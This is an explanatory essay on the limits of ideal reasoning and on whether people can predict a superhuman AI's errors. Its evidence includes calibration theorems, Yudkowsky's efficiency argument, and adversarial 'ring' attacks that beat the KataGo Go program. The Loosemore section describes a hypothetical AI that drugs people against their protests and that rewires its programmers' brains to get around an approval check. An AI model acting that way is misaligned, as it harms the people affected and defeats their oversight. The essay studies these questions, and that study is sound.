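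The theorem's weakness is that it treats all possible answers as equally likely. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) measures the structure in data by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string, so nearly all the cases in Wolpert's average contain no pattern to learn. Real data sets are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, such as airline delay records, into images and found that networks designed for vision could learn from them. A general preference for simple patterns seems to work on many unrelated problems.

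Belot accepts that learning becomes possible under strong enough assumptions. For instance, one can easily estimate a coin's bias if one already knows that the bias is fixed and the tosses are independent. He concludes that choosing a way of learning amounts to betting on what the world is like. Goldblum's results suggest that a bet on simplicity is usually right.

This reply works better against Wolpert's theorem than against Putnam's argument. A program can generate the sequence that defeats a predictor by running the predictor with a few extra lines of code. The sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor, and simplicity alone does not rule it out. Such sequences are unlikely in practice because rain and disease don't depend on a predictor's forecasts. An opponent's behaviour can depend on them if the opponent has a copy of the predictor and something to gain from its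 mistakes.

### What ideal reasoning would cost

Prediction involves facts that the reasoner does not have yet. But no finite mind can have even logical omniscience, the philosophers' term for knowing everything that follows from what one already believes. "It is raining" implies "it is raining or 4 is odd", "it is raining or 6 is odd", and so on without end.

Reasoners miss important consequences of what they accept, as well as useless ones. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. It followed from axioms that mathematicians had accepted for decades, but nobody knew this until Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. More memory and speed would help only up to a point. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every statement and every set of axioms, whether the statement follows.

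Mathematicians clearly learned something from Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion, so under some theories of information, which ignore the effort of deduction, the conclusion seems to carry no new information. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this problem the scandal of deduction, and Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mention it in *Impossibility Results in AI*.

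Standard probability theory makes the same demand by requiring a probability of 1 for every logical truth. If nobody has calculated a particular digit of pi, someone who gives a 10% chance that it is a 7 breaks this rule, since the only correct values are 0 and 1. But 10% is a sensible answer. If every such gap counted as a reasoning error, no mind could avoid all errors, but for a rather uninteresting reason. A fairer test is whether the reasoner used its available time and computing power well.

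Even finite problems quickly become too large to solve exactly. A doctor who considers 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient faces 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. With 300 facts there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programs avoid listing the combinations by using a Bayesian network, which records only which facts directly influence which others.

This often helps, but not always. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that worked for all of them would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast method. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even computing approximate answers with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard. Both results concern the worst case, and many useful networks are easy to calculate with. In the hard cases, faster hardware helps little.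 If each added fact doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue that reasoning well means making the best use of limited time and computing power, a view they call resource rationality. On this view, some systematic errors are part of the best available strategy.

Anchoring is one example. Suppose a reasoner starts from a number that is 64 too high, and each round of thought halves the remaining error. If the effort of a round is as undesirable as an error of 3, the first four rounds are worthwhile because they reduce the error by 32, 16, 8 and 4. A fifth would reduce it by only 2. The reasoner should therefore stop with an answer that is 4 too high, which is a systematic error toward the starting number. If each round took a tenth of the effort, the best stopping point would leave an error of 0.5. Reducing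 the effort of thinking shrinks the bias, but removing it completely is still not worthwhile.

Researchers can make almost any bias look efficient if they wait until they have seen it to decide how much time and effort to assume reasoning takes. An explanation based on efficiency is more convincing when it predicts a result in advance, for example that anchoring will weaken when accuracy matters more. It also fits some errors badly, such as the usual wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, which takes only a few seconds to check.

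### Certain of being calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid found a problem with the hope that a reasoner that cannot avoid mistakes might still know how often it makes them. He considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. Her probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, so nobody can combine bets she considers fair into one she is certain to lose. She is also a Bayesian, meaning she uses those laws to update her probabilities on new evidence.

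Someone may choose which days to check by any rule that doesn't depend on that day's weather or anything later. Dawid proved that if the checks go on forever, the forecaster must give a probability of 1 to being well calibrated, meaning that the proportion of rainy days among those checked will approach her average forecast for those days. Each forecast already reflects everything she knows, so she expects an average error of zero every day. To her, the errors are like winnings in a fair game, and their average approaches zero in the long run.

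This certainty is a problem when the evidence contradicts it. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day has a 50% chance of exceeding, and that 80 out of 100 days turn out warmer than she named. By her own probabilities, the chance of at least 80 was less than one in a billion. An onlooker would conclude that her figures are too low and raise the next one. She cannot coherently do the same, because she believes each figure already takes her earlier misses into account. Dawid concludes that a forecaster should treat her own probabilities like the output of a statistical program and revise or replace them when their record is poor, though he admits that this is incoherent.

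Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, objected that the theorem assumes a forecaster who has decided in advance how she would respond to every possible observation, including future discoveries in meteorology. No human can do that. Kadane also pointed out that coherence guarantees little. A person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will probably be wrong within a week.

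Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could take account of her own record and be well calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Belot explains why in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), using a version of Putnam's construction. If it snows every time the forecaster gives snow a chance below 50%, and never when she gives it a chance of 50% or more, she cannot be well calibrated. Belot notes that forecasters who choose their forecasts partly at random can stay well calibrated in some versions of this setup, such as those in which the weather is already fixed when the random choice is made.

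*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) describes the same certainty in a different setting ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose a Bayesian sees a sequence one bit at a time and must judge whether it eventually becomes constant. She is open-minded, so no finite amount of data settles the question for her. If she sees 0s until she thinks it more likely than not that the sequence has become constant, then a mixture of bits until she thinks the opposite, and this pattern repeats, she will change her mind forever. Belot proves that typical sequences have this effect on her, yet before she starts she must assign a probability of zero to changing her mind forever. He objects to a theory of rationality that requires such arrogance.

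Simon Huttegger argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that the worry largely disappears for reasoners who make a large but finite number of observations. *Pride and Probability* (2024) shows that convergence to the truth is typical for several natural classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class includes problems where it is not typical.

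Another response is to drop countable additivity, the rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities. A Bayesian can then doubt that she will reach the truth. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that some of the "modest" probabilities proposed for this can lead her to become certain of something false.

Huttegger's point matters most in practice, because no real system makes infinitely many forecasts. Certainty about the infinite future does a forecaster little harm if other people can check her forecasts. But her probabilities can be consistent, and she can be confident in them, without their being accurate, so anyone deciding how far to trust her needs a record of how her forecasts turned out.

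### How far the proofs reach

These results rule out a perfect reasoner for open-ended learning and inference, but a program can be perfect at a small enough task. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 20,000 arrangements of the board, so a program can store the best move for each and never make a mistake. The proofs also don't prevent a machine from answering every version of the bat-and-ball problem correctly.

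The proofs also don't show how often errors happen. A predictor with a defeating sequence might fail on a tenth of the questions people ask, or on one in a trillion, and we can find out which only by measuring. Language models also make false statements for statistical reasons unrelated to Putnam's argument.

Humans face the same limits. If a computer could in principle simulate a person's reasoning, that person has a defeating sequence too. Even if it could not, Belot's counting argument would still apply, because it covers every method of prediction, computable or not. Someone who rejects an AI's conclusion merely because no reasoner is perfect has equal reason to reject their own conclusions.

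A person may be sure that some sequence will defeat a superior predictor and still have no idea which of the predictor's next thousand answers will be wrong. To write out that sequence, the person would have to work out the predictor's forecasts one after another, and may not be able to.

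## The argument that a superior mind makes no error people could predict

Every reasoner fails somewhere, but people may be unable to predict where a mind much better than theirs will fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, has long argued that we should expect a superintelligence to have this property, which he calls efficiency.

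### What efficiency means

An agent is epistemically efficient if an observer cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is an estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. People should not expect a superintelligence's estimate to be, say, 10% too high, because the superintelligence could use the same reasoning that led them to expect this and lower its estimate.

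*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a version of this argument in which advanced aliens estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. In this version, people have no reason to expect the aliens to overlook how light hydrogen atoms are and so guess about 10% low, because if a person can think of that, so can the aliens.

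An efficient estimate can still have a large error. The Sun contains roughly 9 × 10⁵⁶ hydrogen atoms, so even an estimate within a thousandth of a percent could miss by about 10⁵² atoms. An efficient system can also be less accurate than an inefficient one. A system whose estimates are 20% too high or 20% too low, with nothing to show which, can be efficient, while one whose estimates are always 1% too low is far more accurate but not efficient relative to anyone who has noticed the pattern.

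There are some errors that no mind can avoid. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by only about 40 days. A superintelligence might find patterns in the chaos that people have missed, but neither it nor people could recover the information that the chaos has made unpredictable, so these errors give people no advantage over it.

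Instrumental efficiency is the same idea applied to plans. An agent is efficient relative to an observer who cannot think of a plan that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chooses. When Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, makes a move that looks bad, an ordinary player should assume they have missed something. Carlsen is efficient relative to that player but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program that is stronger than he is. Efficiency requires a larger gap in skill than winning does. An opponent who is only moderately better than you will win most games but sometimes make blunders that you recognise.

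### The comparison with markets

Yudkowsky's main real-world example is the stock market. Suppose your uncle buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he loves the Super Mario games. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had heard of it, and the shares cost a dollar, the first fund to find out would buy them until the price rose. Traders who profit from a piece of knowledge move the price towards what that knowledge implies, until no profit is left.

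Prices can still be badly wrong. The claim is only that hardly anyone can reliably predict, for example, a 10% change in a large American company's share price over the next month. It allows for exceptions, such as some of Yudkowsky and Soares's friends, who made money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect prices.

A short record can also make people think they have found a predictable error. Someone who sells options, contracts that can require large payments if a price moves far enough, may earn a steady income for years and then lose all of it in one crash.

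A market price is hard to outguess because outsiders who spot an error can make money by correcting it. Companies, however, can go on making mistakes that many people have noticed. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had thought for years that it should. Until then, they had no way to profit by correcting the mistake themselves. Nothing inside a single mind automatically corrects errors the way traders do, so the argument that a superior mind makes no predictable errors has to rest on its ability to correct itself.

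### The self-correction argument

A reader's comment on Arbital's entry puts that case as a short proof:

1. A superintelligence corrects any bias it knows it has.
2. It predicts its own remaining errors at least as well as people do.
3. Therefore no person can predict its errors.

If a person could predict that the system's estimates of some quantity would be 10% too high, the system could predict this too and would already have lowered them.

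Probability theory contains a precise version of this. Let *S* be everything the system knows and *H* everything the person knows, and suppose that *H* is part of *S*. If the system's estimate of a quantity *X* is the correct average value of *X* given *S*, then

E[*X* − E(*X* | *S*) | *H*] = 0

The person should expect the system's error to be zero on average, though the actual error may be large. This holds only if the system draws the correct conclusions from what it knows and the person knows nothing that the system does not. The system's greater intelligence does not guarantee either condition.

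### Whether knowing of a bias removes it

Some biases disappear once the reasoner knows about them. The owner of a scale that always reads four pounds low can add four pounds. Anchoring could be almost as easy to fix. If the reasoner who started 64 too high knows that each round of thought halves the error, one round is enough to find the right answer. The estimate falls by 32, so another 32 of error remains, and the reasoner can subtract it.

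Optical illusions are a slightly harder case, because two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But that person no longer believes they are unequal, so a perceptual bias need not lead to a biased belief if there is time to correct it.

Often, though, a reasoner can tell that it makes errors but not which answers are wrong. If one in twenty of a system's yes-or-no answers is wrong, reversing answers at random would spoil about nineteen right ones for every wrong one it fixed. An observer who has noticed that all the errors involve leap days can predict them, even though the system can tell only how often it errs.

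The premise also assumes that the system has a reason to correct what it says. A salesman may know that his delivery dates are optimistic and leave them that way because they bring in orders. His beliefs are accurate, but his customers can learn to predict that deliveries will come later than he says. The self-correction argument therefore extends from a system's beliefs to its statements only if the system is trying to inform people.

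### Whether a system can foresee its own errors

If a system checks its conclusions with the same biased faculty that produced them, it may approve every one, just as a carpenter with a stretched tape measure cannot discover the problem by measuring the same board twice. The carpenter finds out when the board doesn't fit. A system can similarly compare its forecasts with what happened, even if it has no insight into how it made them. The premise is therefore most plausible where results arrive quickly and clearly.

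Even a good record helps only a reasoner that can learn from it. Dawid's forecaster, for example, could not coherently raise its temperature forecasts, even though any onlooker could see they were too low.

People may also notice a system's errors because their minds work differently from it. Software that recognises images can mislabel a picture after changes too slight for people to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which such software responded consistently to features of the data invisible to people. If the software consulted the same features again, it would presumably produce the same wrong label, but anyone looking at the picture can see the mistake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that human optical illusions might seem just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't share them.

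They argue more generally that intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals, and that it varies with the goal and the environment rather than being a single quantity. An agent can therefore be brilliant at one task and poor at another that looks similar. They expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious. On this view, foreseeing one's own errors is another ability that a system might lack even if it has many others. More intelligent people, for instance, are not clearly better at seeing their own biases.

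This is a good reason not to take the premise for granted, but it doesn't refute it. A system could be much better at some things than at others and still be better than people at all of them. Knowing which of one's estimates to trust is useful for almost any goal, so training that rewards success should tend to improve this ability, at least for errors that are common during training and significantly reduce the reward.

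The reader who proposed the proof treats the premise as true by definition, since a superintelligence is better than people at every such task. That makes the argument harder to dispute but less useful, because nobody could apply it to a real system without first showing that the system meets the definition, including that it foresees its own errors better than people do.

A system can also predict its own errors better than people do and still lack some of what people know about them. Suppose a system's estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 and a person's have a typical error of 3. Neither is biased, their errors are independent, and no other information is available. The best combined estimate gives the system's estimate a weight of nine-tenths and the person's one-tenth. If the person's estimate is 5 higher than the system's, then the system's is too low by 0.5 on average.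 The system is far more accurate than the person, but the person can still predict the direction of its error unless it has already taken the person's estimate into account.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence should be able to use any thought process a person can. This may be true of arguments, but a person may also have seen something that the system has not. And a system that could think of an argument may not do so before it answers.

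People can also choose where to look for errors. One kind of case in which a system errs predictably is enough to show that it is not efficient in that domain, and people may be able to run a copy of the system thousands of times to find one. The main test of the argument comes from Go, where researchers have searched for such cases in programs that play far better than any human.

### How much depends on efficiency

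Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that much depends on efficiency. In a reply on Arbital, he wrote that efficiency roughly means being smarter than people in every way, whereas most arguments about superintelligence concern systems that are smarter in some ways. Many of the conclusions people draw about superintelligence follow from efficiency, but almost none require it. A system that runs companies and designs machines better than anyone could still make predictable mistakes about which jokes people will find funny. Correcting those mistakes would hardly make it more dangerous or more valuable. Christiano thought that reaching efficiency mattered fundamentally only for how hard it would be for people to do anything useful.

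Yudkowsky conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. He defended it as a plausible result of enough cognitive power and as a quick reply to people who expect a very clever system to miss something obvious. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI presented as brilliant tries to exterminate life on Earth by lifting a city and dropping it. If much of the audience can think of a surer method, a brilliant system would have thought of one too.

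That use of the idea still holds despite the objections to the proof, because it requires only a system that detects what most people would notice, not one whose errors nobody could ever find.

Christiano's point also applies to trust, because someone can have real information about a system's errors and still do best to accept its estimates almost unchanged. In the example with typical errors of 1 for the system and 3 for the person, the system is not efficient relative to the person. But replacing its estimate with the person's would raise the mean squared error from 1 to 9, and the best possible use of the person's estimate would lower it only to 0.9.

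### Blunders at the edge of ability

A separate argument for expecting superintelligent systems to keep making mistakes is that agents learn much of their skill by trying things and failing. Someone who has read every book on surgery is not yet a surgeon, and a superintelligence attempting something entirely new has no one else's failures to learn from.

Ambition also tends to grow with ability. Climbers who improve move on to steeper routes and may fall as often as before. They also find it hardest to judge their own competence on those routes, because they have the least experience of them.

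One reply is that knowledge reduces the number of times a learner needs to fail, which is why people write textbooks. Existing records may contain enough information for many feats that nobody has tried. A superintelligence could also practise in simulations. A few measured numbers can describe every particle in a simulation of a billion identical particles, so the simulation might stay accurate in situations that nobody has observed.

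Simulation would help less with chaotic systems and with rivals of similar ability. Schwitzgebel points out in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) that the only way to predict another superintelligence's decisions might be to carry out all of its reasoning. If two superintelligences were using their full capacity to respond to each other, neither could foresee the outcome in time.

Another reply is that a superintelligence will make blunders, but that these probably would not make it much easier to resist. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, but errors of that kind don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. People might be no more able to foresee a superintelligence's blunders than chimpanzees are to foresee Wiles's. The superintelligence would then be efficient relative to people and still dangerous by accident, for example if its experiment in new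 physics went wrong. Developers may even make this more likely, because if they repair every failure they can anticipate, only failures they can't anticipate will remain.

The case for continued blunders therefore gives strong reason to think a superintelligence would make errors, but only weak reason to think people could predict them.

### Loosemore's "doctrine of logical infallibility"

A different objection is that warnings about AI assume a machine that cannot doubt its own conclusions. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore discusses a scenario in which an AI with the goal of making people happy decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, and goes ahead despite their protests. Loosemore thinks this makes sense only under a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", by which the AI cannot consider that its reasoning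 may have gone wrong once it has reached a conclusion.

He argues that such a machine would be incoherent. A superintelligence would know that its concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that limited resources force it to cut some searches short, sometimes at a point that affects the answer. It could not know all this and also treat its conclusions as beyond question. If it ignored the evidence against the dopamine plan, it had probably ignored evidence many times before, so it is hard to see how it became superintelligent.

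This is a good argument against a machine that believes itself infallible, but the dopamine scenario does not need such a machine. A reader who replied to Loosemore imagined programmers who try to define benevolence and produce a formula, B001, that differs from what they meant. A superintelligent AI might well realise this but would pursue B001 anyway, because its goal is B001 rather than what the programmers intended. In the same way, a tax adviser can use a loophole while knowing that lawmakers never intended it. The AI in the dopamine scenario can learn from the protests exactly what people want, correct its beliefs, and keep its plan. The self-correction argument assumes a system that corrects every error it can find in its own thinking, which is almost the opposite of Loosemore's machine.

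Loosemore rejected this reply as a restatement of the view he was criticising. He also suggested, more practically, that designers could add code to make the AI check its plans with the programmers before acting. Yudkowsky had considered a similar check and thought it an extremely good idea, but he worried that an AI whose goal was to satisfy the programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore answered that the AI would have to ask permission for the rewiring too. They disagree about whether designers can make the check take priority over the AI's other goals. An AI's confidence in its conclusions would not by itself determine whether it obeyed the check, because that also depends on how well the check is designed.

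Schwitzgebel thinks designers could probably make a superintelligence humble. A philosophy professor who knows far more about Kant than any undergraduate can still allow that a student may be right about some point of interpretation, perhaps by imagining an expert who disagrees. A superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence who disagrees. But doubt alone does not prevent drastic action, since an agent may carry out a plan that it gives only a 60% chance of being the best. *Humble Superintelligence* therefore also recommends that a superintelligence be cautious, trying a small step and waiting to see how others react, and that it habitually seek other people's approval before acting.

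## Superhuman systems with blind spots

Programs that play the board game Go are the best test so far of whether people can predict the errors of a system that plays far better than they do. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Stones of the same colour that connect along the lines form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it.

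KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, adding one position at each step and using the network to judge it. Without search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 steps of search per move, it is much stronger than any human.

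### Training a weak player to win

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played only against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing at random against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

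A program that trains against itself always faces an opponent trying to beat it, so it should encounter the easy tricks during training and learn to counter them. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

The researchers' first attacker won on something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, KataGo passed, and the attacker passed too. Under the strict computer rules KataGo had learned, territory with enemy stones in it did not count, so the attacker won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

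They repeated the training against the repaired program, and the new attacker found a real misjudgement. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it at once, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

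The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 steps of search, and its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It is still a bad Go player. Human amateurs beat it, even though KataGo beats professionals.

People can also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won the same way without computer help. On a public Go server, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a handicap of nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs, including some whose inner workings are not public.

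### Why more search did not remove the flaw

Wang and colleagues found that more search made KataGo only somewhat less vulnerable, which suggests that too little search was not its only problem. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched for a million steps per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million steps, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Search helps so little because it relies on the same flawed network, both to choose which continuations to follow and to score the positions they lead to. If the network rates the ring as safe in all those positions, thousands of further evaluations only repeat the error.

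The search can correct the network's estimate only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, when the rules remove the stones from the board. Filling all the empty points around a large ring takes many moves, and the number of possible continuations multiplies with each one. By the time the search finds the capture, it is often too late to save the ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found another flaw that search corrects more easily. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, then needs to take one back but can't, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. An attacker using this trick won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 steps of search, which is enough for superhuman play, but it did less well against deeper search. The consequences of the mistake appear within a few moves, so a search doesn't have to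 look far ahead to find them.

### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The original attacker lost all 50 of its games against a version from May 2023, even though that version used only 32 steps of search.

The repair did not last, because the researchers could also retrain the attacker. The table shows the results against successive versions of KataGo. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments, and the other figures come from Wang et al. and Tseng et al.

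| Version of KataGo | Steps of search per move | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The win rates depend on the attacker as well as KataGo, so the rise from 27% to 56% does not show that KataGo got worse. But a year and a half of extra training did not remove the flaw.

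The successful attacks were mostly variations on the ring. One used a larger, oblong ring, and others changed the stones inside it. A human novice who has learned to defend against one ring can defend against the rest. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea.

Tseng and colleagues tried two stronger remedies. In one, they alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against the attacker for nine rounds, which gave KataGo partial protection. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 steps. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

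The other remedy was to change the type of network, which KataGo's main developer, David Wu, had suggested was the cause. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it may judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. A ring could cause errors if information passed from stone to stone circles back and the network counts the same empty points twice. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a retrained ring attacker beat it in 78% of games.

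That result leaves self-play as a likely cause. Rings are rare in ordinary games between two copies of the same program, so the network gets little practice with them. Both copies also share the blind spot, so nothing steers either one toward creating rings.

### The best human against KataGo

The world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, still can't beat KataGo by ordinary means on equal terms. In July 2026 he won a three-game match against it by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Before the match he said that beating an AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He made a serious mistake in the first game after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%, and lost it as a result.

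The result still surprised many experts. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months and concluded that its weakness was that it didn't take desperate risks when it was behind, as it is from the start of a handicap game. He won the last game by quietly securing territory and avoiding complicated fights.

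Shin needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by playing well, while Pelrine could give it nine stones and still win by steering the game into its blind spot. They played different versions of the program under different conditions, but the difference is still large. A system's strength in normal play can be a poor guide to how it performs against someone who knows where it fails.

### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

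We can tell that KataGo has misjudged the ring because it loses the game. Many of a superhuman system's judgements are never tested this way. If a chess program rates a position as slightly better for White, no human is good enough to tell whether it is right.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for errors by comparing a system's answers with one another. Suppose a forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team cannot win without getting through the group stage, so these forecasts break the conjunction rule from the Linda problem, and at least one must be wrong however the tournament turns out.

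In general, a check needs a relation *P* between questions that guarantees a relation *Q* between the correct answers. A system *f* passes if, for all questions,

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

A single violation proves that the system has made an error, though not which answer is wrong.

Chess has several such relations. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position. Swapping the colours and the player to move does too. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation. The evaluation should also hardly change after the move that the program rates best.

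Fluri and colleagues applied these checks to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). They generated 200,000 positions without pawns and rotated or reflected each one. The ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, by more than 0.25 in 0.6%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Rotating or reflecting the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to zero because White could force checkmate. A beginner could tell from the two estimates that something was wrong, without being able to judge either position.

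More search reduced these failures, but slowly. Eight times as much search cut their number by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the discrepancy. The relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each doubling of search removed roughly 30% to 47% of the remaining failures. If this trend continued, removing 99.9% of them would take about 2,000 to 500,000 times as much search.

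Other chess programs may do better. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao et al., 2025) describes two studies of Stockfish, one of the strongest. The first found many inconsistencies in its ratings. The second reproduced them, but found that Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched more deeply. For each position, there was a depth beyond which the discrepancies disappeared. Deeper search can therefore correct at least some misjudgements that shallower search misses.

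Language models are far less consistent judges of chess. Hu and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate 500 positions before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model's two ratings were within three pawns' worth of each other for only 10.6% of the positions. The models often declared the rotated position illegal. These models are not superhuman at rating chess positions, but consistency checks also work on questions whose correct answers nobody knows. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions in 2023, adding crimes to a suspect's record sometimes made the model more likely to grant bail.

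We learn much less when a system passes a consistency check than when it fails one. A chess program that overrated knights by the same amount in every position could give a board and its mirror image identical ratings and be wrong about both. Consistency checks are good at exposing judgements that depend on something irrelevant, such as which way round the board is, but they miss mistakes the system makes the same way every time.

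### Easy questions and unreliable answers

Language models can do far more kinds of task than a Go program, and it is harder to guess which ones they will fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contrasts the models' failures on simple tasks with achievements such as a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students. Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, found that models from more than one company miscounted when asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them.

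The exam has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The families cover 20 basic skills, such as simple arithmetic, counting objects and following a formatting instruction. In one question, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get every variant in a family right on every try, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could answer the questions at least some of the time, so they mostly lacked reliability rather than ability.

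A small error rate can grow quickly in this way. Suppose that a model gets 97% of its answers right, and that to pass a family it must answer four questions correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in total. If its errors fell at random, it would pass about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). If they all fell in the same few families, it would pass up to 97%. By this calculation, a score of 85.8% means that the errors cluster heavily, and someone who knows where they cluster can predict some of them.

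The errors cluster partly by type of task, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This resembles KataGo's trouble with the ring. A model that has misread the colour of a letter can reason at length without correcting the mistake, whereas reworking a sum may well reveal a slip. Whether longer reasoning also removes the biases that models share with people is a separate question.

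The exam does not measure how often models fail in everyday use. A starting question was kept only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The selection process also looked for failures that would seem absurd. The best models probably score above 97% on easy questions not selected this way. A person counting mugs in picture after picture might also miscount at least once.

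The weak spots also change. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. A list of known failures can therefore go out of date within months, even if models still fail at some tasks.

### Which errors people could predict

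The ring attack shows that a system can be far better than people at a task and still make errors in it that they can predict. Anyone who knows about the ring can identify positions where KataGo greatly overestimates its chances of winning. In those positions KataGo is not epistemically efficient relative to that person, even if it would win every normal game between them.

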